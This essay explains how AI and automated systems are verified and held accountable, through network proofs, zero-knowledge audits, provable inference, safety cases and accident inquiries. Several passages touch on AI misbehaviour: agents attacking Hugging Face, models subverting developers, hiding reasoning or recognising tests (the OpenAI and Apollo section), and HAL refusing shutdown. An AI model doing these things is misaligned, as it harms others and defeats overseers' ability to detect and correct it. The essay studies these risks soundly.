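Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, with exact numerical limits for "near" and "from the left". Reluplex also found an input that violated another desired property. An engineer can run the network on that input and see the mistake.

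These proofs cover only the advice the system gives. Showing that two aircraft never collide would also require a model of how they fly and how soon they respond to that advice. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its answers also depended on rounding errors staying small.

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. Current tools such as α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors, can handle image-recognition networks with millions. The annual competition for these tools has included one with about 138 million, but asked only whether slight changes to particular pictures could alter the network's answer. The usual property of this kind is:

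∀x′ [ ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε → label(x′) = label(x) ]

The formula requires every picture x′ within a small distance ε of the picture x to receive the same label as x. It does not require that label to be correct, and it does not constrain the label of the next picture the camera takes.

Size is only part of the problem, because the desired behavior must also be written as a formula. Katz and colleagues could write useful rules for ACAS Xu because its five inputs are physical quantities, so "near and from the left" is a range of numbers, but nobody can define "a pedestrian" as a range of pixel values. Large language models have both problems. They are thousands of times bigger than the largest network in the competition, and nobody has a formula for most of what people want from them. Unless researchers can build proofs from an understanding of how such networks work inside, premise 4 fails for the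 network as a whole, though it can still hold for a monitor around the network or for a small component like those in ACAS Xu.

### Checking a rule that stays secret

A bank that publishes all its thresholds helps money launderers, just as a tax office helps tax evaders if it publishes its rules for choosing whom to audit. *Accountable Algorithms* proposes a way for such bodies to prove that they made every decision by consistently applying one announced set of rules, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. Publishing the rules would not be enough to prove this, since a person could read them and still wonder whether an official had singled her out on a whim.

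The protocol relies on two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. To make a commitment, the authority computes a short code c from its rule f and a secret random number r, then publishes c. Nobody can work out the rule from c, and the authority cannot later find a different rule that gives the same code. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* describes how such proofs work in practice. Programmers rewrite the computation as a series of additions and multiplications, C, and the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which C(x, w) = y, where the input x and the output y are public.

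For a benefits office, the protocol would run as follows.

1. Before taking any claims, the office commits to its rule and puts the commitment in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. If the rule involves chance, as in a lottery, the office also commits to a random number. It later combines this with a number from a public source outside its control, so it cannot repeat the draw until it likes the winners.
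3. When a woman claims, the office commits to her data, applies the rule and tells her the result.
4. It gives her a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to her committed data, produces that result.
5. She or her adviser checks the proof against the log, where everyone can see that all claimants' proofs refer to the same rule.
6. If a court or inspector needs to see the rule itself, it orders the office to open the commitment and confirms that the contents match the code.

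The claimant learns that the office applied the same rule to her as to everyone else, but not whether the rule is fair, a limit that Kroll and colleagues state explicitly. An office that refused everyone born in March would pass every check in the first five steps, and only a forum with the power to demand the sixth step could find out why it refused them. The method can also prove chosen facts about a hidden rule, such as that it never uses a claimant's race.

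In *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes later tested the protocol against a formal definition of accountability, which requires a protocol to identify exactly the parties whose misconduct caused a violation. A group S counts as a cause if three conditions hold: the violation happened and everyone in S broke the protocol; the same violation would still have happened if all the other rule-breakers had followed the protocol; and no smaller group within S meets the first two conditions.

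Suppose a hospital splits the key to its patient records between two doctors, who combine their halves to leak a file. The definition identifies them as a pair, because neither could have leaked it alone. If two doctors each misuse their own complete keys on different files, it identifies each of them separately. This precisely answers part of the problem of many hands.

The definition depends on which alternative histories the investigator considers. In an example from the paper, a doctor makes an improper request and the chief of medicine signs it. The doctor could have made it by another route that needed no second signature. If the investigator includes that possibility, the doctor alone is a sufficient cause and the chief is not blamed. To name both, the investigator must compare only histories in which the request took the same route. People have to make that choice before a program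 can compute the verdict.

When Künnemann and colleagues applied their method to *Accountable Algorithms*, they proposed two fixes to the protocol and gave a machine-checked proof that both fixes make both participants accountable. For each case study, they split the definition of accountability into 7 to 31 smaller properties, and the software verified most of these in tenths of a second. Specialists had designed the *Accountable Algorithms* protocol for accountability, but it still needed correction once somebody stated exactly whom it had to identify. The correction concerns detection, which is only part of accountability in Bovens's sense.

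### Whether the proven machine is the one in use

A regulator can accept every proof so far and still object that the company may have verified one program and installed another. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* cites Volkswagen's emissions software, which behaved differently in tests than on the road. Such a switch is easy in an AI service because the customer sees only the reply. The provider can send a request to a cheaper model or update the approved one overnight, and an intruder can alter the replies.

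One answer is hardware attestation. A protected chip computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer installed. An auditor then compares this fingerprint with that of the verified program. Attestation takes little computation, but it adds the chip's design, its manufacturer and the secrecy of its key to the trusted base, and researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors.

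Cryptographic proofs do not rely on the chip. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report singles out proof of which model version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful, because it would let an auditor check whether outside evaluations still apply to the model in use. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for this purpose. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It then attaches to each reply a proof that anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check without seeing the weights (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió una respuesta*, 2026).

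Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these measurements:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving, on one H100 graphics processor with 24 CPU cores | About 110 tokens (word fragments) a second |
| Size of one proof, for a request of 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
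| Time to check one proof, without a graphics processor | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Preparation for each model | About 39 minutes, which covers some 16 million requests |
| Graphics-processor time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model. But a million such requests a day would produce 19 terabytes of proofs, and few providers would multiply their computing bill by 70 to generate a proof for every reply.

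Providers may not have to prove every reply. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* finds full zero-knowledge proofs most suitable for audits on demand, and describes a scheme that needs less computation because it proves a random sample of replies and commits the provider to a record of the rest. If a provider proves a random 1 per cent of its replies and secretly substitutes the model in 300 of them, the chance of catching it is about 95 per cent. If it substitutes the model in only one, the chance is 1 per cent. Sampling therefore suits a regulator checking for widespread substitution, but a claimant who disputes a single decision needs a proof of that decision, which the office could produce afterwards from the committed data.

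The FlashProve paper lists many limits. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than many real conversations use, and works only with "mixture of experts" models, which activate only part of the network for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and measuring how long proofs take might reveal something about the weights.

FlashProve proves what a whole-number version of the model produces when it always picks the highest-scoring token, but commercial services usually calculate with rounded decimals and often choose among tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies that researchers generated with decimal arithmetic matched the whole-number version at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail a strict check unless it changed how it ran the model. FlashProve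 also offers a check that tolerates some differences, but this gives weaker assurance.

The software has its own trusted base. Anthropic's team wrote one verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only what the protocol's security theorem covers. A faster C++ verifier, intended for daily use, agreed with the Lean version on every test proof but has no formal guarantee. The team does not promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code describe the same system, and Help Net Security notes that someone therefore has to compare them by hand. Ticong adds that Anthropic does not maintain the code and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

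FlashProve answers the regulator's objection in principle, and an auditor could practically use it on selected short requests. For a program like Alice's, an outsider could now combine two kinds of evidence: a certificate that the program with a given fingerprint uses the published weights, and a proof that this program produced the score of 9. For a language model, only the second kind is available. An auditor can establish that a hospital's chatbot is the model that evaluators tested last spring, which is useful if a patient is harmed. This doesn't establish that the chatbot behaves safely, because there is still no such proof for the model itself.

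Cryptography also cannot show that the data are accurate. If a clerk records the woman's account as 80 days old when it is 100, the program correctly adds 3 points, the certificate is valid and the fingerprint matches. To contest the score, she needs to see the figure the clerk entered.

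## Reconstructing a system's premises and the argument for its safety

The clerk's mistake about the age of the account is a false premise, and neither the certificate nor the fingerprint reveals it. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power try to put all of a system's premises in one place by writing an assurance argument, which uses evidence and assumptions to support the claim that the system is acceptable for a stated use. If the claim is about safety, they call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

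### A drone and its fence

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides an assurance argument into claims, evidence and steps. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, a measurement or an experiment. Each step establishes a claim from evidence or from smaller claims (sub-claims), and the last step establishes the argument's main claim.

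One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that AI controls and that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, a "geofence". A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a component a guard. With invented figures, the argument might have these premises:

1. The navigation system's reported position is never wrong by more than 5 metres.
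2. Ten times a second, the guard compares the reported distance to the fence with 60 metres, and it takes over the controls if the distance is less.
3. The drone never flies faster than 20 metres per second.
4. Once the guard has the controls, the drone stops and lands within 45 metres.

The conclusion is that the drone is never outside the fence. At the last reading before the guard takes over, the reported distance is at least 60 metres, so the true distance is at least 55. The drone covers at most 2 metres before the next reading and 45 more while stopping, which leaves 8 metres to spare.

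An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. This one is not valid yet, because if someone launches the drone from outside the fence, all four premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The argument needs a fifth premise, that the drone takes off at least 60 metres inside the fence. A theorem prover would not have accepted the proof without it.

A sound argument is valid and has true premises. No theorem prover can establish that the navigation error stays below 5 metres, because that depends on satellites, receivers and nearby buildings. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about AI systems that reason by formal logic. Some methods of automated deduction guarantee validity, but the premises may come from an informal model that nobody has validated. They recall the "expert systems" of the 1980s, in which individually reasonable rules could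 contradict one another. Contradictory premises are especially dangerous in an assurance argument because every conclusion follows from them, including that the system is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the work of assurance accordingly. Engineers first validate the requirements by showing that a system that met them would be safe in its surroundings. They then verify that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the implementation satisfies the specification, and that anything in the implementation that nobody asked for does no unacceptable harm. In the drone, that last check might turn up a maintenance mode that lets a technician's laptop drive the motors without going through the guard.

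Unlike validation, verification can in principle be perfectly accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby think assumptions about the environment are often the hardest part of the job and the most prone to mistakes. For the drone, a proof can settle whether the guard's program makes the comparison correctly, but people have to judge whether the navigation tests took place in the right locations and whether staff will follow the rule about take-off.

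### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why an argument might fail. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as a flight log that shows the drone outside the fence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the 45-metre stopping distance comes from 200 test flights, all on calm days. The measurements may be accurate, but they are weak evidence of the stopping distance in wind. Safety engineers also use the term "undermining defeater" for a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as a faulty measuring instrument.

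A tailwind can make two premises of the drone argument false at once. If the limit of 20 metres per second is a speed through the air, a tailwind of 10 metres per second gives the drone a ground speed of 30 metres per second. If the stopping distance grows with the square of ground speed, it rises from 45 metres to 101, and the drone may end up 49 metres outside the fence. The 8 metres to spare are enough for a tailwind of only about 1.6 metres per second.

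The engineers can answer this defeater by moving the trigger from 60 metres to 110 and forbidding flights in winds above 10 metres per second. The wind limit then becomes another premise of the argument, and whoever launches the drone is accountable for keeping to it.

Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong argument to be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have dealt with every credible defeater and do not expect new information to overturn the conclusion. They also want critics to challenge it. A good argument also lets engineers conclude more from a test. If they know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n is about even. If they were already 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, a judgement that someone must defend, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the same test makes another 10n hours without failure likely.

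### Letting software assemble the argument

A company that updates its model every week cannot rewrite a long safety case by hand each time. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a machine-readable record for every safety claim, which states the property, how someone measured it, the result, the conditions and where to find the evidence. Rules then combine the records. One example concerns a system that answers questions from documents it retrieves:

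Valid(Truthful) → Verified(DataAccuracy) ∧ Verified(Retrieval)

If the data are inaccurate or the search misses too many relevant documents, the claim that the system is truthful fails, and software can block its release. But a system that passes both checks may still be untruthful, since it could find the right document and misquote it. Zhao's sample release policy accepts the claim once software has verified its supporting evidence, so the policy depends on the further premise that accurate data and good retrieval are enough to make the system truthful. Software can apply that premise to every new version, but it can't verify that the premise is true.

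Zhao's rule for combining two image classifiers has a similar weakness. One scores 0.8 for robustness and the other 0.6, and Zhao suggests the lower score as a conservative value for the pair. But if the scores are the share of attacked pictures that each classifier gets right, and the two fail on different pictures, both may be right on only 40 per cent. A combination that needs them to agree could then score below 0.6.

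### An argument recovered from a system card

Many AI companies have published safety claims without a complete argument connecting them. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues tried to recover the requirements behind one such publication, OpenAI's 2025 account of how it tested GPT-5 and what protections it added. Two annotators collected 74 claims from the system card, settled disagreements with a third expert, and inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed intended to support. They also drew diagrams that separate the grounds for a claim from its warrant, the reason those grounds support it.

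The evidence was uneven. Of the 74 claims, 29 supported a single requirement about biological and chemical capabilities, but only one supported the requirement that GPT-5 "shall be fair". Another requirement, about users who become emotionally dependent on the model, described research that OpenAI intended to do rather than measurable behaviour. The card did not define "safeguard", so the annotators had to choose a meaning. GPT-5 could meet several requirements just by doing better than earlier models, for example by making up facts less often. A model could do that and still make up too many facts for use in a hospital.

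This kind of reconstruction is useful for finding gaps, but it gives a forum less than a safety case would. Outsiders wrote the 22 requirements, so OpenAI could deny having accepted any of them. It would find it harder to deny accepting a premise its own managers had signed before releasing the model.

### Warsaw, 1993: when has an aeroplane landed?

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died, one of them a pilot. Readers can reconstruct the premise that failed from the report of Poland's accident investigation commission.

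After landing, an A320 slows down by means of its wheel brakes, reverse thrust and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could cause a crash, so Airbus designed the software to block them until the aeroplane was on the ground. Because no sensor measures "on the ground" directly, the software relied on weight and wheel speed. The spoilers would open if each main landing leg carried at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the main wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. The reversers needed the weight on both legs. For the spoilers, the design assumed:

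OnGround → ( WeightOnBothLegs ∨ WheelsAt72Knots )

The crew had received a warning about shifting winds, so they approached faster than usual and with one wing low. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left leg touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the aeroplane was on the ground, but only one leg carried weight and the wheels were sliding on water instead of spinning up, so the software kept the spoilers and reversers closed for 755 metres. The wheel brakes took about another four seconds to start working. The aeroplane left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

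Bloomfield and Rushby credit the computer scientist Michael Jackson with the insight that requirements should describe changes in the world. The requirement here was to slow an aeroplane after landing, but the specification was written only in terms of weights and wheel speeds. The software followed the specification exactly. An engineer could even have proved that the specification met the requirement, using the assumption that connected them.

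Airbus had set the two conditions, and the certifying authorities had accepted them. The conditions were written down, but the commission criticised the operations manual for telling pilots too little about how much longer a landing could become. It nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause, and listed the braking design and the manual as factors that had affected the crew's actions. Airbus later reduced the weight required on each landing gear leg.

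### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the design left out

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone.

The car had detected Herzberg well before it hit her. Bloomfield and Rushby list how its sensor systems classified her as it approached:

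| Seconds before impact | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Bicycle |

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the software predicted an object's path partly from its type and discarded the object's earlier positions whenever the type changed. As a result, it never detected that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the software identified an emergency, it waited a second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms.

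The car was travelling at about 19 metres per second. If it could brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 26 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed. The first "bicycle" classification came 2.6 seconds before impact, and braking then or earlier would have left enough room to stop. A requirement to brake for anything solid in the car's path would not have depended on the classification.

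Uber's engineers had decided what the software should consider, but nobody had written a requirement for people crossing the road where no crossing existed. The fault was an omission, which is harder to find than a false statement because there is no text to criticise. Engineers doing a hazard analysis might have found it by asking what the car would do in that situation. The NTSB criticised Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks as inadequate.

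Uber also relied on the premise that a person would watch the road and intervene. The NTSB named the operator's failure to do so as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing of the road as contributing factors. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

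A guard as simple as the drone's would not have solved Uber's problem, because a car's guard has to detect other people and vehicles, while the drone's needs only a position. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers have to choose between simple guards, which they can assure but which brake crudely, and guards that perceive the road through machine learning, which they cannot yet assure. Volvo's own emergency braking was a guard of the cruder kind, but Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving.

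### Robodebt: a program that did what its designers asked

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits according to what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, in the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared benefit records with annual earnings from the tax office. If a recipient did not supply fortnightly figures to explain a difference, the system could spread her annual earnings Y evenly over the year:

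income in every fortnight = Y / 26

The government then demanded repayment of any benefit that exceeded what someone with that income should have received.

Suppose, with made-up rates, that a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. A woman earns $1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13, when she earns nothing. She is entitled to every payment. But her annual earnings of $16,900 average $650 a fortnight, so the formula cuts her entitlement by $275 for each fortnight she claimed and produces a debt of 13 × $275 = $3,575.

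A verifier could have proved that the program carried out this calculation correctly for every recipient. The calculation could be right for someone with steady earnings, but the law did not allow the government to treat an average as proof of what a person earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised this way was unlawful.

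In this case people had written down both the premise and the objection to it. The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and ministers took it to Cabinet in 2015 without that warning. A published specification might have let welfare lawyers outside government raise the problem earlier. But the responsible department already had this advice from its own lawyers, so the people who kept it from the decision-makers are also responsible for the failure.

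According to the Federal Court, the government claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 recipients and collected A$751 million. The royal commission heard from families of people who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. Taxpayers later paid for the refunds and compensation, including A$112 million in a 2021 settlement and a further A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in 2025. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct.

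### Fault types and who would answer

Investigators can sort faults by comparing the specification, the recorded behaviour and the conditions at the time.

| Fault | What the investigator finds | Example | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumption | The system met its specification, but the world differed from what the specification assumed | The A320's test for being on the ground | Whoever vouched for the assumption, and the authority that accepted it |
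| Missing requirement | The specification did not cover the dangerous situation | Pedestrians outside a crossing in Tempe | Whoever analysed the hazards and approved the list of requirements |
| Wrong requirement | The system did harm by doing what the specification demanded | Robodebt's averaging | The body that approved the rule, and anyone who withheld a known objection |
| Implementation departing from specification | The records show behaviour that the specification forbids | A car that must brake within half a second brakes after 0.7 | The developers, and whoever verified their work |
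| Use outside stated conditions | The operator exceeded a limit that the maker had stated | Someone flies the drone in a gale despite the wind limit | The operator, and the maker too if the limit was hard to find or to follow |

Accidents often involve several of these faults. Uber's missing requirement caused harm partly because of a false assumption about the operator, and Robodebt combined an unlawful rule with a false assumption about steady income. The classification can also depend on what people wrote down. Ariane 5's faulty routine came from Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly, so the number that caused the crash had always been small enough for the routine to handle. If the original team had stated that limit as a condition of reuse, the Ariane 5 team would have to answer for ignoring it. Otherwise, the original team would have to explain the omission.

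The official findings in Warsaw and Tempe put most weight on the people at the controls. Nissenbaum feared that people would blame the computer and look no further, but these cases suggest that they may also blame the nearest person for failing to make up for a system's bad design. Although the pilots and the operator did make mistakes, with a signed list of premises an investigator would have had to ask who decided that the aeroplane would always register a landing, and who decided that one person could watch the road for hours.

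This partly supports premise 5, that recorded premises can show what went wrong and who is accountable for it. Inquiries reconstructed all three failures from technical records, documents and witnesses, without a formal specification. Stated premises would have made the work quicker and left less to argue about. They would have helped least with Tempe, where the premise that mattered was missing.

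### The objection from confirmation bias

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long made this objection to safety cases. She thinks safety engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who try to prove it is safe explain away evidence that it isn't.

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod is her side's best example. In 2006 one of these patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the work had been little more than a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was already safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the fire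 hazard, and an independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to stop them.

Defenders of safety cases reply that this bias affects anyone who wants a project to go ahead, including a team that only runs tests. An explicit argument at least gives critics specific claims to attack. Its authors can record every defeater raised and their answer to it, and the organisation can assign someone else to look for more. Formal proof also removes one opportunity for wishful thinking, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps even when the author believes they are right.

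The reply is persuasive only if the critic is able and willing to stop the project. The Nimrod nominally had an independent adviser, and a formal checker would not have noticed a hazard that nobody had modelled. The case for accountability is stronger than the case for prevention. The Nimrod's poor safety case did not save the crew, but Haddon-Cave could use it to identify who had assessed the hazard badly and who had approved the result, and he criticised organisations and individuals by name.

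### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has also become a safety problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

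The argument would draw on three protections. Developers would reduce the chance that training rewards bad behaviour, contain the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and monitor what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

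*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the safety case and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and the company takes this into account in performance reviews. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI would start a plan to pause all the affected runs at once.

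The dissent report and the pause rule deal directly with confirmation bias and defeaters, and naming one responsible leader reduces the problem of many hands. The weakness is the forum, because the reviewers with a veto are executives of the company that wants the model. Internal oversight bodies would see the safety cases, auditors would get enough access to check them, and the public would receive findings from investigations of serious incidents. These measures are useful, but none gives an outside body the power to stop a run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that full adoption would be a very large improvement on current practice.

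OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. This works much less well if the same cause defeats all the layers, as fog can impair two sensors at once. A model's ability to recognise the tests might be such a cause.

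Four outside organisations also agreed in November to assess OpenAI's safeguards. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests and red-teaming fail to provoke any subversion.
- No model has tried to subvert those intentions while OpenAI was using it internally.
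- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

These claims depend on one another. If a model could hide its reasoning, finding no subversion in tests or internal use would be much weaker evidence that none had occurred. The claim about detection therefore needs the most scrutiny, and evidence for it must include cases where assessors know that a model is hiding something.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Outsiders may therefore learn that a premise is in doubt without seeing the evidence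 needed to decide whether it is false.

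## Recovering the reasoning of learned models

Investigators could identify the premise that failed at Warsaw because Airbus engineers had chosen it and written it into the aeroplane's software. When a network learns from data, nobody writes down its premises, so an investigator first has to find out what they are and whether a person would call them reasons. Researchers have looked for these premises in the network's internal mechanism and in the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Some engineers avoid the search by making the decision depend on written rules outside the network.

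### Explaining a decision and justifying it

*Logic, Accountability and Design* (Pearce, 2024) uses HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to illustrate the problem. HAL refuses an astronaut's order, and the astronaut asks why. In Pearce's version, HAL replies that it has read his lips, that he plans to disconnect it, and that this would reduce the mission's chance of success to 0.05 per cent. The reply gives a causal explanation of the refusal but no justification, which would have to show that the refusal was right by some moral or social standard.

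The explanation for a decision can also differ from its justification when the decision is correct. Suppose the law limits a benefit to households with an income below $1,500 a month, and an office uses a model trained on its past decisions. The model refuses a woman whose household income is $1,800. Testers change one entry on her form at a time and find that only a different postcode would have changed the result. The explanation for the refusal is therefore her postcode. The justification is that her household income is above the legal limit, which is a sound reason even though it had no part in producing the decision.

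A tribunal hearing her appeal needs only the justification. But her neighbour, who has the same postcode and an income of $1,000, may be refused too, and nobody would predict that from the justification. Anyone deciding whether the office may keep using the model therefore needs the explanation as well.

### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation could support a proof of how well a model performs. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right for 99.92 per cent of all possible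 inputs.

Each model had a single attention head, a component that sets how much weight each input number gets. Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. With the input 10, 12, 9, 3, the head gives about 90 per cent of its attention to the 12, so the model outputs 12.

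The simplest proof of accuracy runs the model on every possible input, without using any of this. There are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, which is manageable here but infeasible for longer inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. Roughly, if the model is right when the remaining places hold copies of one smaller number, and right when they hold copies of another, it is also right when they hold a mixture, so the mixtures need no separate check. Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

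| Proof | Average accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Skip the mixtures | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

The refinement in the last two rows shows how understanding a network can improve a guarantee with almost no extra work. Suppose two parts of a network both respond to the same number. When the number is 1, the first part adds 10 to the score of the right answer and the second subtracts 10. When it is 2, they do the reverse. The total is always zero, but someone who studies each part separately has to allow for both subtracting 10 at once, a total of −20. Knowing that both parts depend on the same number rules this out.

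A proof must allow for the worst possible behaviour of whatever its author hasn't explained. A better explanation leaves fewer cases to check, which shortens the proof, or smaller errors to allow for, which tightens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found some support for the second effect among proofs of the same length. They could prove higher accuracy for models whose attention came closer to depending on size alone, as in their explanation.

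This gives an auditor a way to test a developer's explanation. A proof built on a wrong explanation is still valid, but the accuracy it guarantees is low, so a developer can't obtain a strong guarantee from an explanation that is merely plausible. By contrast, the proofs about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks established what the networks advise in certain situations, but not how they arrive at that advice.

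The main obstacle to extending this work to larger models is that small unexplained errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices with a small error in each. The worst-case total of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guaranteed accuracy fell to almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. Their models had one layer and lacked some standard components. Large language models have dozens of layers, and each adds more errors to bound.

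### Extracting a program from a network

Another approach is to replace the network with an ordinary program that does the same thing. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built an automatic method for doing this with small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their method has four stages:

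1. Train the smallest network that performs the task perfectly in tests.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its behaviour.
3. Group its hidden states into clusters and treat each cluster as a distinct state.
4. Search for the shortest formulas that describe how one state leads to the next, and write them as Python code.

For a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four clusters. Four states can store two bits, and these turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry. If b is the carry from the previous column and c and d are the digits to be added, the extracted program computes:

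digit = b ⊕ c ⊕ d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so the digit is 1 when an odd number of b, c and d are 1. This is the method children learn for adding in columns. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length. They had to write that proof by hand.

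The method recovered a program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not solve. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write programs directly from example inputs and outputs, solved 30. The 62 tasks were favourable cases, because Michaud and colleagues had already excluded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. The method failed when the states were too noisy to separate cleanly, and when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, as one did to find the most common number in a list.

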